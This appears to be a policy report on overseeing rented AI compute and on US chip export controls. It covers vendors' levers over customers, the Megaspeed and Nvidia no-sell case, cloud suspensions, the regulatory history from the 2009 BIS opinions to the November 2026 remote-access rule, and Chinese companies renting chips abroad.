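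Oversight is easier to justify if it applies only to the largest users. The hospital group that fine-tunes a model on 64 chips for two weeks uses about 3 × 10^22 operations, less than 1/300 of what the customer with 10,000 chips uses. A rule could therefore cover the larger customer and exempt the hospital group. Data-protection laws are also less of an obstacle to overseeing the largest users, which are companies, since these laws mainly protect individuals.

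Heim and colleagues suggest that providers keep most records to themselves and pass them on only when they have reasonable grounds to suspect a violation or when the law requires it. This protects honest customers, but it relies on the provider to suspect a company that may be paying it millions of dollars a month. Automatic reporting of totals, such as chip-hours above a fixed limit, leaves less to the provider's judgement and still reveals nothing about the customer's methods. For customers in allied countries, Heim and colleagues suggest that the provider report to the customer's own government instead of the US government.

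Totals don't show what a job involved, such as whether a developer trained a model on dangerous biological data. The most promising idea for checking this is an attested summary. The customer's work stays sealed inside the trusted execution environment, which signs a short statement about it, for example that the job used fewer than 10^25 operations or that the model took a certain safety test. The provider or regulator can check the signature without seeing anything else about the work. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes how chips could support this with built-in meters that count clock cycles or other signs of activity.

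In 2024, nobody had fully proved such summaries in commercial use, and Heim and colleagues called for work to keep them from slowing customers down. Until the summaries are ready, confidential computing makes oversight harder, because it removes the provider's last technical means of looking at the content. With summaries, a regulator could learn more than it can today while the provider learned less. But the customer has to agree to produce them, and a company with something to hide will not volunteer, so providers would have to require them from customers renting the largest clusters.

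## When do vendors restrict or cut off their customers?

In the best-documented cases of 2025 and 2026, vendors restricted or cut off customers after a government imposed sanctions, an agency asked for records or a newspaper published an investigation. Vendors seldom cut off a customer because of something they noticed in its data. How much the customer lost depended largely on whether the vendor ran the customer's machines or had only sold them.

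### The levers, and how quickly each one works

A chip maker mostly has power over a customer's next order, while a compute provider can interrupt work that is running now.

| Lever | Who can use it | How soon the customer feels it | What the customer keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal to sell | Chip maker or server maker | At its next order, which may be a year away | All the chips it already has |
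| A later place in the delivery queue | Chip maker or server maker | Weeks to months | Its order and its existing chips |
| Loss of partner status | Chip maker | Months, as it loses priority for new chips | Its existing chips and perhaps other sellers |
| Acceptable-use terms | Compute provider or software maker | A day or less if a provider enforces them by suspension | Any use that the terms allow |
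| Suspension | Compute provider | Minutes | Its contract, and its data if the provider restores access |
| Non-renewal | Compute provider, lessor or software maker | When the term ends, which may be years away | Full use until then |
| Withdrawal of updates | Software maker | Months, as faults and security holes build up | The software it has installed |

Cloud contracts give providers wide discretion to suspend customers. Amazon's 2025 standard cloud agreement lets the company suspend a customer "immediately upon notice" if it decides that the customer's use is a security risk, could expose Amazon to liability or breaches the agreement. Google's 2025 standard terms give a customer 24 hours to correct a breach of the acceptable-use policy, but let Google suspend the customer at once if it believes the law requires it. A customer that rents thousands of chips negotiates its own contract and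 can presumably get better protection.

Licences for chip software are slower and harder to enforce. In late 2017, Nvidia added a clause to the driver licence for its GeForce gaming cards, under which the software was "not licensed for datacenter deployment", except for blockchain work. The cards still ran in data centers, but the clause gave Nvidia legal grounds to object and gave commercial operators a reason to buy its more expensive data-center chips. Nvidia can also end a user's CUDA licence if the user doesn't fix a breach within 30 days of notice, but copies of the software already on the user's machines keep working.

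Delaying deliveries is the hardest way of restricting a customer to detect, because a shipment can be late for many reasons. In 2024, Jonathan Ross, then chief executive of the chip designer Groq, told the Wall Street Journal that companies feared Nvidia would delay their orders if it learned they were talking to a rival. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had told investors that month that the company allocated its chips fairly.

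Huang has also presented the loss of support as a deterrent to smuggling. In May 2025 he told members of the House Foreign Affairs Committee that nobody would risk losing Nvidia's parts and repairs, according to a New York Times investigation carried by The Business Times, *Nvidia ignored warning signs as Chinese chip smuggling fears rose*. But smuggling appears profitable enough to outweigh that loss. A rack of B300 chips cost about $600,000 internationally in 2026 but reportedly sold for about $2.8 million in China that October, according to TechRadar's *Nvidia reportedly tells data center customers to trim exposure*. At those prices, someone who diverted 50 racks would gain $110 million before other costs.

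### Microsoft's two suspensions of 2025

In August 2025, The Guardian, +972 Magazine and Local Call reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft began a review and announced on 25 September that it had disabled some of the unit's storage and AI services. It said it had relied on its own business records and had not looked at the unit's content. Microsoft could therefore make a decision using ordinary records, but only after reporters had told it what to look for. The Guardian also reported that the unit had moved the recordings out within days of the August article, more than a month before Microsoft acted.

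Microsoft moved much faster against Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner in which the Russian company Rosneft owns 49%. The European Union sanctioned Nayara on 18 July 2025, and four days later Microsoft cut off the refiner's email and other services. Nayara argued that neither Indian nor US law required this and went to the Delhi High Court on 28 July. Microsoft restored the services two days later.

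Neither dispute involved rented AI chips, but a similar mistake with them would be expensive. If a provider wrongly suspended a customer with 10,000 H100s for eight days, the customer would lose about $5 million of computing at the April 2026 rate that BCG gives. It might also miss its model's release date, and standard cloud contracts rarely compensate a customer for that.

### Megaspeed and Nvidia's no-sell list

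The most important AI chip case of 2026 concerns Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. It began in 2023 as a spin-off from the overseas business of 7Road, a Chinese games and cloud company, according to 聯合新聞網's *禁售的輝達AI晶片是否流向中國*, a Taiwanese summary of New York Times reporting. Megaspeed bought about $4.6 billion of Nvidia equipment and rented much of it to the Chinese company Alibaba, according to a Bloomberg review of trade records cited in NextShark's *U.S. blacklists Megaspeed, the Nvidia chip buyer in the Huang scandal*. Renting chips in Southeast Asia to a Chinese company was not in itself illegal at the time, but Megaspeed is accused of helping to move chips into China, which it denies.

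The Commerce Department opened its inquiry in 2024. That September, US officials visited a data center in Malaysia used by Megaspeed's subsidiary Speedmatrix and found some chips still in their boxes. They suspected the chips might be bound for China but had no firm evidence. Nvidia said in 2025 that it had confirmed Megaspeed was headquartered in Singapore and had no Chinese shareholders, and that it had found no sign of diversion.

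The Commerce and Justice Departments described what happened next in a joint statement in November 2026. In May 2025, Commerce asked Nvidia for its records "concerning direct or indirect sales to Megaspeed", according to the statement as quoted in Khaleej Times' *US confirms probing Megaspeed over chip exports following Nvidia scandal* (2026). In June 2025, Nvidia put Megaspeed on its no-sell list, and Commerce agents and Singapore police inspected Megaspeed together. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation, but had not charged Megaspeed by late November 2026.

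Nvidia did not disclose the block until November 2026, by which time it was clear that hardware had continued to arrive. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Nvidia hardware worth $800 million reached a firm* cites shipping records showing that more than $800 million of Nvidia hardware, most of it listed as containing Blackwell chips, reached Speedmatrix between October 2025 and February 2026. *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Bloomberg separately found $787 million of imports after the cut-off. The similar figures suggest that both outlets counted largely the same shipments.

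It is still unclear why the shipments continued. Tom's Hardware's *US government confirms criminal investigation into Singapore company* says the hardware may have come from third parties or from Nvidia, and reports Nvidia's argument that Commerce had given it permission to ship to Megaspeed. Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, said in November 2026 that the "voluntary block remains in place". A no-sell list works only if it covers the customer's subsidiaries and server makers follow it too, because Nvidia's chips often reach cloud companies inside other manufacturers' servers. Nvidia was still naming Megaspeed as a cloud partner in November 2026, which suggests that the people who ran its partner programme were not using the same list.

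The Commerce Department added Megaspeed and six linked companies to its Entity List on 23 November 2026, 17 months after Nvidia's own block. President Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick may have waited to protect relations with China, according to The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*. A vendor's private list can therefore restrict a customer while a government hesitates for diplomatic reasons, if the vendor enforces it.

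When a listed company applies for a licence, BIS refuses by default. Chris McGuire, a former US export-control official, argued that the listing would barely affect Megaspeed's chip purchases, because most of Nvidia's processors come from Taiwan and Commerce left out a designation that extends the list to many foreign-made goods. But Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* reports that another US rule already covers advanced AI chips wherever they are made. If so, the gap is limited to less powerful hardware.

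The listing could also stop Megaspeed from using the chips it already has. Malaysia said it would advise its data centers not to host, lease space to or serve the seven companies, according to HotNews.ro's *Mișcarea făcută de Washington în scandalul Nvidia, după revenirea lui Jensen Huang*. A company can keep running its existing chips when a chip maker refuses to sell it more, but it has to switch them off if it loses its building and power.

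One of the seven is Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singapore unit of Alibaba. Alibaba calls its listing "erroneous" and says Apex never diverted restricted chips. Wallstreet-online's *Nvidia-Affäre* (2026) reports that Megaspeed says it complies with US export controls and has hired a US law firm to count its GPUs and review its compliance. The count should be informative, because it is much easier to establish whether chips are missing than what a seller knew or intended.

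### What changed at Nvidia

Huang resigned in mid-November 2026 after scrutiny of his ties to a former Megaspeed executive, and Colette Kress, the chief financial officer, ran the company in his absence. The board reinstated him on 23 November. In between, it set up a committee of independent directors to oversee national security and export controls. Nvidia also began looking for a chief compliance officer, who will report to a board committee, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO*. Reporting to a board committee gives the officer a way around a chief executive who wants to keep a customer.

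Before these changes, responsibility for compliance seems to have been unclear. About three dozen of Nvidia's 42,000 employees worked on global trade compliance, according to the New York Times. Representative Gregory Meeks said Huang had told lawmakers that Teter was in charge of it, and that Teter had then told them he was not (The Standard's *Nvidia's top lawyer contradicts CEO Huang in interview, US lawmakers say* (2026)). Daniel Newman, a technology analyst, partly defended the company, saying that "checking the box was sufficient" in its industry and that regulators should specify exactly what they want.

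Lawmakers said that Huang acknowledged on 1 December that some Nvidia chips had been diverted to China, which he had denied for years. He maintained that, to his knowledge, Megaspeed had not diverted any. Two days later, Huang (2026), in *Statement of Jensen Huang*, told the Senate Banking Committee he believed that Nvidia had sold no restricted chips to customers it thought were diverting them to China or would do so. A vendor can meet that standard without investigating its customers closely, because it is then less likely to find reasons to suspect them.

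### A reported limit on Chinese customers

Nvidia has reportedly begun to screen cloud companies by their customers as well as their owners. In early November 2026, the Financial Times reported that Nvidia had told cloud companies to sell at least 51% of their services to non-Chinese customers. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tells data center operators to limit business from Chinese customers*, sales staff gave the instruction verbally, and it applies worldwide but only to new contracts. Two weeks later, CNBC reported that Nvidia would not sell to companies that rent more than half of their GPUs to Chinese companies.

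Nvidia has not confirmed the policy. The Financial Times cited five people, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia caps Chinese cloud customers at 49%, FT reports* (2026), and CNBC cited two, according to UA.News' *Nvidia will not sell chips to clients renting out more than 50%*. Some such policy probably exists, since both news organisations reported much the same thing, but its terms are less certain because nobody has published a written version.

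The reports disagree about what Nvidia measures. CNBC refers to GPUs, while TechRadar refers to revenue. Suppose a cloud company rents 5,500 chips to Chinese customers at $3 an hour each and 4,500 to others at $5. Chinese customers use 55% of its chips but provide 42% of its revenue, so the company would fail a test based on GPUs but pass one based on revenue.

Either version limits how much a cloud company can depend on Chinese customers, but not how much computing those customers can rent. A company with 100,000 chips could rent 49,000 of them to a single Chinese developer, about three times as many as Meta used to train Llama 3 405B. A company with 1,000 chips would lose its supply if it rented 600 of them to small Chinese start-ups. The policy is separate from the 50% test that BIS included in its own rule that month.

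In 2026, Nvidia has more than halved the number of Asian companies that may buy its AI chips, TechRadar reports. A cloud company in Singapore complained that it was hard to find enough international customers outside the United States and that strict enforcement would "definitely hurt business". Some demand may move to other regions. CNBC reported in November that the Chinese AI developer Moonshot AI had sought access to Nvidia chips in Europe, after the US government accused it in July of using them in East Asia.

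Nvidia had also warned customers in recent months that both they and the company could face legal action under the Remote Access Security Act, a bill before Congress, according to ABP Live's *Nvidia Warns Customers Of Legal Trouble Over China's Access To AI Chips*. A vendor that expects a new law has good reason to restrict customers it has doubts about in advance.

### When is a doubtful customer worth keeping?

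In purely commercial terms, a vendor compares the profit from a doubtful customer with the chance of a penalty multiplied by its cost. Suppose a cloud company that may be serving prohibited users wants to buy 10,000 chips at $40,000 each, and the chip maker would earn $200 million on the $400 million order. US law allows BIS to fine a company up to twice the value of an unlawful transaction, or $800 million here. Legal fees and lost business might bring the total to $1 billion. If the chip maker puts the chance of this outcome at 30%, the expected cost is $300 million, which exceeds the $200 million profit, so it should refuse the order.

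A revenue share could change that decision. If the cloud company rents out the chips 80% of the time at $6 an hour, a 10% share would bring the chip maker about $42 million a year, or $210 million over five years. Including the profit on the hardware, the chip maker would earn $410 million, more than the expected penalty.

Better usage data could restore a vendor's incentive to cut off a prohibited user. Under the US Export Administration Regulations, a company that is aware of a high probability that something is true counts as knowing it, and the Bureau of Industry and Security can infer knowledge from a company's deliberate avoidance of the facts. A chip maker whose monthly reports named a prohibited user would struggle to claim it didn't know. If the reports raised the chance of a $1 billion penalty to 50%, the expected cost would be $500 million.

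| Arrangement | Chip maker's gain | Chance of penalty | Expected cost | Does the sale pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outright sale | $200 million | 30% | $300 million | No |
| Sale with a revenue share | $410 million | 30% | $300 million | Yes |
| Revenue share and detailed usage reports | $410 million | 50% | $500 million | No |

A chip maker that understands this may prefer not to receive customers' names, and it can collect its share using only revenue totals. A government that wants vendors to know more would therefore have to require the fuller reports. These could also help an honest vendor spot a problem early, stop selling and disclose the problem to BIS in return for a lower fine.

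Actual fines have been well below the maximum. In 2023, the disk-drive maker Seagate agreed to pay $300 million to settle charges that it had unlawfully sold about $1.1 billion of drives to the Chinese company Huawei. At the same ratio of fine to sales, the fine in the example would be about $109 million. Even with the other $200 million of costs, the sale would then be financially worthwhile in all three rows of the table.

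However, the example assumes that nobody else wants the chips. When chips are scarce, the chip maker can sell them to another customer, so refusing a doubtful buyer costs it almost nothing. This may help explain how Nvidia could afford to drop so many Asian buyers in a year of shortage.

A revenue guarantee makes it more expensive for the vendor if a customer is removed later. Suppose a cloud company with the same Nvidia guarantee as Sharon AI evicts a tenant that uses 5,000 chips and cannot find a replacement. At the guaranteed rate of about $2.33 per chip-hour, Nvidia might have to pay up to $102 million a year to cover the shortfall, which would give it a direct financial interest in the tenant staying.

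Some of the harm a customer can cause a vendor does not depend on the size of its orders. On 19 November 2026, California's attorney general served Nvidia with a subpoena about whether its chips had reached China and what it had told investors, according to Observer's *Why Nvidia’s Board Reversed Course and Brought Jensen Huang Back as CEO* (2026). Megaspeed's $4.6 billion of purchases over several years came to less than 5% of Nvidia's revenue in the single quarter that ended in July 2026. Losing such a customer would have mattered little to Nvidia as a whole compared with a dispute with its own government, but a sales team with a target to meet could easily give more weight to the lost sales.

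Individuals also face penalties that a company cannot take on for them. By November 2026, US prosecutors had charged 17 people in six chip-smuggling investigations. Taiwanese prosecutors charged nine people in August, including an Nvidia employee, over an alleged scheme to send 74 servers with Blackwell chips to China.

### Objections, and what customers can do

Foreign customers such as Nayara object that a US company can halt their work because of a law they had no part in making. Another dispute began in May 2025, when the Associated Press reported that the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court had lost his Microsoft email account after the United States imposed sanctions on him. Microsoft denied suspending services to the court, but the court later decided to replace Microsoft's office software with a German product.

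Owning chips protects a customer well against suspension, because no provider controls its access to them. Megaspeed, for example, could keep running its existing chips after Nvidia stopped selling to it. This protection weakens over time, because an owner still needs spare parts, software updates and eventually new chips. An owner that rents space for its chips also depends on its landlord, as Malaysia's advice to data centers shows.

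Customers of a domestic cloud can take it to court in their own country, and a foreign government has less power to give it orders. But if the cloud runs on Nvidia's chips, Nvidia can still refuse to sell it more. Full independence also requires domestic chips, which few countries can make. Alibaba is trying to switch to them. Its chief executive, Eddie Wu, said in November 2026 that the company was training the next generation of its Qwen models on chips from its own design subsidiary, T-Head, and that it would turn to Chinese chips in response to the latest US restrictions. Each time a vendor uses its power over supply, it gives customers another reason to seek independence.

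A second objection is that vendors decide in private. Nvidia kept its block on Megaspeed secret for 17 months, and a cloud company that wanted to challenge the reported 51% rule would have no text to cite. The Entity List is fairer in this respect because BIS publishes it with brief reasons and a listed company can ask to be removed. Alibaba says it will use every legal route to contest Apex's listing.

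Contracts could offer similar protection. A provider could promise to give its reasons, allow the customer a few days to respond and retrieve its data, and have someone outside the sales and compliance teams review the decision. However, notice also gives a customer that is misusing the service time to move its work elsewhere, as Unit 8200 reportedly did. A sensible contract would let the provider suspend service immediately where delay could cause serious harm, but require a review within days. Notice is less risky when a chip maker refuses a sale, because the customer has no new chips to move.

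Vendors may also use compliance as a cover for favouring their own partners. In the example above, a chip maker earns about $20,000 from each chip it sells outright and about $41,000 from each chip it sells with a revenue share. When chips are scarce, it has a reason to send them to the clouds that share revenue, and it could tell rival clouds that background checks are delaying their orders. Nvidia has financial ties to several neoclouds, including CoreWeave and Lambda, but the public record does not show that it has used export compliance to help them.

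Competition law offers some remedy to customers who are cut off. US law generally leaves a company free to choose its customers, and courts intervene mainly when a monopolist refuses to deal in order to protect its monopoly. European law is stricter with dominant companies. They need an objective reason to refuse an established customer, though a genuine export restriction would usually count as one. In 2024, the French competition authority expressed concern about the industry's dependence on CUDA and about Nvidia's investments in cloud providers such as CoreWeave. But a competition case takes years, and a neocloud that has lost its place in the queue for chips may run out of money within months.

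Competition law can also conflict with export control, so a vendor that refuses Chinese customers to comply with US rules may have to defend that decision to Chinese regulators. China approved Nvidia's 2020 purchase of the networking company Mellanox on condition that Nvidia keep supplying Chinese customers on fair terms. In September 2025, China's market regulator said a preliminary investigation had found that Nvidia had broken the country's antitrust law and the conditions of that approval. Nvidia said it complied with the law in all respects.

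## Why did US export controls on chips not clearly cover rented computing?

US export law controls the sending of items, but customers who rent computing power use the chips remotely and never receive them. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the statute behind the EAR, lets the president control the export, re-export and in-country transfer of items, meaning commodities, software and technology. A data center could therefore sell computing power to customers in a country to which it could not have shipped the chips without a licence, as the law firm Freshfields explains in *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026). This position dates from a 2009 BIS letter, written long before BIS controlled AI chips.

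### The advisory opinions of 2009 to 2014

In October 2008, a company asked BIS whether the EAR applied to grid and cloud computing, in which customers run programs on somebody else's machines over the internet. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2009) replied in an advisory opinion that providing computing capacity was a service outside the EAR, because the provider was "not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology" to the user. If the provider also sent controlled software or unpublished technical manuals to the customer, it would be exporting those, but the computing would remain outside the EAR.

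BIS drew two further conclusions that later mattered for AI. It said that the provider is not the exporter of results that a customer takes out of the country, and that, because the service is outside the EAR, the provider has no duty to ask about the customer's nationality.

Providers still faced some restrictions under the opinion. Americans needed a licence for any service they knew would directly assist chemical or biological weapons work anywhere, or missile work in certain countries. BIS also warned that Treasury sanctions might apply. Those sanctions can cover services as well as goods, so the gap was specific to export controls.

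BIS had previously restricted remote use by attaching conditions to the machine. Under one licence exception for exported computers, nationals of Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Sudan and Syria could not use the computer in person or over a network. In 2009, BIS kept that condition for single machines whose users the owner could tell apart, but dropped it for clouds that spread work over many machines, where nobody could tell which user was on which machine.

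That practical reason does not apply to much of today's AI rental. When a company reserves 2,000 whole servers for three years, both it and its provider know exactly which machines it is using. BIS's main reasoning still applies, however, because the servers do not move.

Two later opinions extended the same approach. In 2011, BIS decided that a cloud provider did not need export licences for foreign IT staff who could see customers' controlled data, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins in *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026). In its *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014), BIS found that software is not exported when a foreign customer uses it on an American server without downloading it. A 2016 amendment to the EAR dealt with encrypted files that companies store abroad but did not address the use of processors.

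Latham & Watkins point out that the three opinions depended on particular facts, concerned providers more than users, and were never meant as a full set of rules for the cloud. But an industry had grown up around them by the time BIS began restricting AI chips in 2022.

### October 2023: chips "for" a Chinese company

The 2022 controls stopped shipments of advanced chips to China, but a Chinese company could still buy them for a data center in another country. BIS closed that route in October 2023 with *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), which required a licence to send advanced chips almost anywhere in the world if they were "for" a restricted-country company, such as one headquartered in China.

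Suppose a Japanese cloud company buys 10,000 chips and rents them all to a Chinese developer. Whether the seller needed a licence depends on what "for" means. The chips could be for the Japanese company, which receives them, or for the Chinese developer, which benefits from them.

The narrower reading has good support in BIS's document. Its example was a cloud provider headquartered in China, which would own or operate the chips itself. BIS also asked the public what additional regulations might be needed for customers who use rented infrastructure to develop large AI models, which suggests that the new rule did not already cover them. Covington's *U.S. Expands October 7, 2022 Export Controls Restrictions on Advanced Computing* (2023), another law firm's guide for clients, said that the rule placed no restrictions on IaaS providers.

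The broader reading rests mainly on the rule's purpose. BIS wanted to prevent Chinese companies from using servers in other countries to keep training AI models, which they can do on rented servers as well as on their own. In a related provision, BIS referred to products going "to or for" such a company, which suggests that "for" covers cases that "to" does not. But a note to that provision says the company must be a party to the transaction, for example as purchaser or end user, and it is debatable whether a cloud tenant is the end user of a chip.

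Most companies followed the narrower reading until November 2026, when BIS announced a different one. Even the broader reading would have left a gap, because the licence requirement depended on what the exporter knew at the time of export. The requirement would not have applied if a cloud provider bought chips and found a Chinese tenant a year later.

The gap was larger in some countries than in others. The 2023 rule required a licence for advanced chips going to Vietnam and most Gulf states, whoever the buyer was, and BIS can attach conditions to a licence, including conditions on remote users. The rule required no licence for ordinary local buyers in Japan, Singapore, Malaysia or Indonesia, so BIS could not attach conditions to those sales.

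Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) answered BIS's question in its *comment on advanced computing chips rule*, advising against controls on American companies that rent computing to Chinese ones. This was partly because it thought BIS had already dealt with the most worrying case, Chinese cloud companies' own data centers abroad. The large deals of the next three years instead mostly involved local companies in Asia renting to Chinese tenants.

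At this stage, BIS also proposed in *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) that American cloud companies verify their foreign customers' identities. The government would have learned who was renting without requiring anyone to get a licence.

### The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025

A week before President Biden left office, BIS issued its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. It extended the licence requirement for the most powerful chips to the whole world but exempted many sales, with the easiest terms for companies based in the United States and 18 partner countries. It also controlled the unpublished weights of the most advanced models, with a threshold of 10^26 training operations.

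In *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), BIS still did not treat rental as an export. It regulated cloud computing indirectly, by controlling the chips used to provide it and the model weights produced with it.

A company in a partner country that wanted chips without a licence had to sign a certificate promising not to rent them out for training a controlled model if the customer, or its ultimate parent, was based outside the partner countries. This revived the approach BIS had used for exported computers before 2009, which attached restrictions on users to the hardware.

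The second provision was a "red flag", a warning sign that obliges a company to look more closely. It applied to any provider helping to train a controlled model for a company based outside the partner countries. Because model weights are digital and easy to send, BIS saw a substantial risk that the customer would export them without the necessary licence, in which case the provider would have aided a violation. The provider was supposed to ask whether the customer meant to export the model. If so, it had to apply for a licence or tell the customer to get one. This partly reversed BIS's 2009 advice to providers that customers were responsible for their own results.

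Both provisions applied only to very large training runs. The 10,000 H100s in the earlier example produced about 10^25 operations in 30 days, so a tenant renting that many chips would have needed ten months of continuous training to reach the threshold. The provisions did not cover running a finished model for users. A developer that intended to publish its model's weights, as Alibaba often does with Qwen, could also have argued that neither provision applied to it.

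The rule took effect on 13 January 2025, but companies did not have to comply until 15 May. On 13 May, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule, would formally rescind it and would later replace it, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*. The cloud provisions therefore never bound anyone in practice. The older chip controls stayed in force, as the National Law Review noted, including the 2023 rule, in which the meaning of the word "for" was unclear.

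### The guidance of May 2025

On the day it dropped the AI Diffusion Rule, BIS published a two-page *BIS Policy Statement on Controls that May Apply to Advanced Computing* (2025) on training AI models for restricted-country companies. It described three activities that might need a licence:

- selling chips to a cloud provider that will use them to train models for such a company;
- transferring chips already in a provider's hands to a new user or a new use for that purpose;
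- supporting such training in any way, if the person giving the support is American.

All three also depended on the company knowing that the model would serve weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. Under this guidance, a Malaysian cloud company needed a licence if it knew it was training a model for a Chinese military intelligence unit, but not if it was training a shopping assistant for Alibaba.

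The difficult cases lie between these two. A general-purpose model can both write advertisements and sort intercepted messages, and its developer may sell it to anyone. BIS did not say how likely military use of such a model had to be before a provider counted as knowing about it, or how a provider that cannot see its tenants' work should judge that likelihood.

It was also unclear whether renting out a cluster counted as the second activity, an in-country transfer, which BIS defines as a change of end use or end user. If a tenant who logs in from Shanghai counts as a new end user, the rental could itself be a transfer, which the law already covers. If the provider remains the end user because it keeps the machines, there has been no transfer. The 2009 opinion favours the second view, because BIS accepted there that the customer was buying a service.

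BIS added a threat that did not depend on these definitions. It could put a foreign company on the Entity List for training models that might support military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction, "even where no violation of the EAR occurs". A cloud provider in Jakarta or Osaka could lose its supply of American chips without breaking the law.

The rules hardly changed for ordinary commercial work. In July 2026, Freshfields wrote that US export controls still did not generally prohibit data centers from selling remote access to customers doing such work. By then the House of Representatives had passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS explicit power over remote use, but the Senate had not.

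### How Chinese companies used the gap

In November 2025, the Wall Street Journal traced about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to a data center in Jakarta. Nvidia had sold them to Aivres, a server maker in California. Inspur, a Chinese company on the Entity List, owns about a third of Aivres. Aivres sold the chips, in 32 racks of 72, to the Indonesian telecoms company Indosat Ooredoo Hutchison for about $100 million. The intended user was INF Tech, an AI start-up in Shanghai.

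Under the reading current at the time, the Indosat deal was lawful as long as nobody involved knew of a military-intelligence or weapons use. The buyer was Indonesian, Indonesia was outside the country groups that required a licence, and the chips stayed in Jakarta. The broader reading of the 2023 rule fits this sort of deal best, because the Chinese user was expected before the racks arrived. Under the AI Diffusion Rule, Indosat would probably have needed a licence or approval as a trusted data-center operator, because its chips came to more than 80 million TPP and the rule's small-order exception stopped at 26.9 million a year for each buyer.

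The Financial Times reported a larger arrangement in December 2025. Tencent, the Chinese internet company, had reportedly gained the use of most of about 15,000 Blackwell chips belonging to Datasection, a Japanese company that had moved from marketing services into AI data centers. The contracts were worth more than $1.2 billion and ran through a third party. At $3 per chip-hour, that sum would pay for 15,000 chips for about three years, so the reported figures are consistent.

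Datasection could buy the chips without a licence because it was a Japanese company in Japan. Tencent's involvement did not change that. The US Defense Department had put Tencent on its list of Chinese military companies in January 2025, a listing Tencent called a mistake, but the list does not itself prohibit renting computers to Tencent. The listing might have led a cautious provider to ask more about military use.

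The Wall Street Journal reported in March 2026 that ByteDance, the Chinese company that created TikTok, was planning an even larger project in Malaysia. It was working with a Southeast Asian provider, Aolani Cloud, on about 500 Blackwell systems with 36,000 chips in total. The hardware would cost more than $2.5 billion. Because the report describes plans, it is weaker evidence than the delivery of racks to Jakarta.

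The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that ByteDance and Alibaba were training their newest language models in Southeast Asian data centers. The practice had grown since April, when the US government restricted sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China. The companies leased capacity in centers that non-Chinese companies owned and operated, which made the arrangement lawful on the usual reading. If Alibaba had bought the same chips for its own data center in Singapore, the seller would have needed a licence under the 2023 rule. Alibaba's reported rentals from Megaspeed worked on the same principle, regardless of what investigators conclude about chips that may have been moved to China.

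The model a tenant takes home can matter more than where the chips that trained it are located. The Wall Street Journal reported that four engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia in March 2025 with suitcases full of hard drives. The drives held data for training a model on about 300 rented servers with Nvidia chips, and the engineers planned to bring the finished model back to China. With the AI Diffusion Rule abandoned, BIS had no working control aimed specifically at model weights.

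### How much computing do Chinese companies rent abroad?

The reported deals allow a rough count. Measured by TPP, a standard Blackwell B200 (about 36,000) counts as roughly 2.25 H100s.

| Chinese user and provider | Location | Chips | Reported value | H100 equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INF Tech, through Indosat | Indonesia | About 2,300 | $100 million for the hardware | About 5,000 |
| Tencent, through Datasection | Japan | Most of 15,000 | Over $1.2 billion in contracts | Up to 34,000 |
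| ByteDance, through Aolani Cloud | Malaysia | 36,000 planned | Over $2.5 billion for the hardware | 81,000 if completed |

Together these come to about 120,000 H100 equivalents, more than seven times the cluster on which Meta trained Llama 3 405B. Without ByteDance's plan, the total falls below 40,000. Megaspeed's $4.6 billion of equipment would be about 106,000 chips at the roughly $43,000 a chip that Indosat paid. If all of them were Blackwells and Alibaba rented every one, the total, including ByteDance's plan, would reach about 360,000 H100 equivalents.

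A range from 40,000 to 360,000 is too wide to show much about how far rental has undermined the chip controls. The upper end is probably too high for these deals, since Alibaba reportedly rented much of Megaspeed's equipment but not necessarily all of it, and some of the chips were older. But it could be too low as an estimate of all Chinese rental abroad, because the count includes only deals that reporters uncovered.

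An official total of these rentals would be hard to produce. A provider could lawfully rent out chips in Malaysia without a licence from BIS, so BIS received no applications to count. Providers also had no general duty to report their Chinese customers.

Intermediaries hide many of the users. Datasection, for example, did not contract directly with Tencent. In August 2024, Reuters examined more than 50 Chinese tender documents and found at least 11 organisations seeking restricted American technology or cloud services. Four named Amazon's cloud as the provider but reached it through Chinese resellers. Some of these purchases were worth less than $30,000, and counting chip shipments would not reveal them.

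The table also omits rental inside the United States. The Information reported in 2024 that ByteDance was renting Nvidia chips from Oracle there. A large American cloud provider can serve a Chinese customer from machines it also uses for others, so there may be no separate cluster to count.

Even a complete list of contracts would not show how much of the rented capacity was used to train models for use in China. ByteDance has hundreds of millions of users outside China, and it might use a cluster in Malaysia mainly to recommend videos to them.

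## What does the US rule of November 2026 on remote access require?

In November 2026, the BIS rule "Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors" began to require licences for AI chips based on who will rent them. A company that supplies advanced chips to a data center outside the United States needs a licence if it knows that the center provides more than a set amount of computing power to companies from restricted countries, most importantly China. The rule also requires a licence for most advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, regardless of who will use them.

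The rule took effect on 19 November, the day it appeared in the Federal Register, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). It is an interim final rule, so companies must obey it while BIS collects comments, which are due by 19 January 2027. Holland & Knight still treated it as in force on 1 December.

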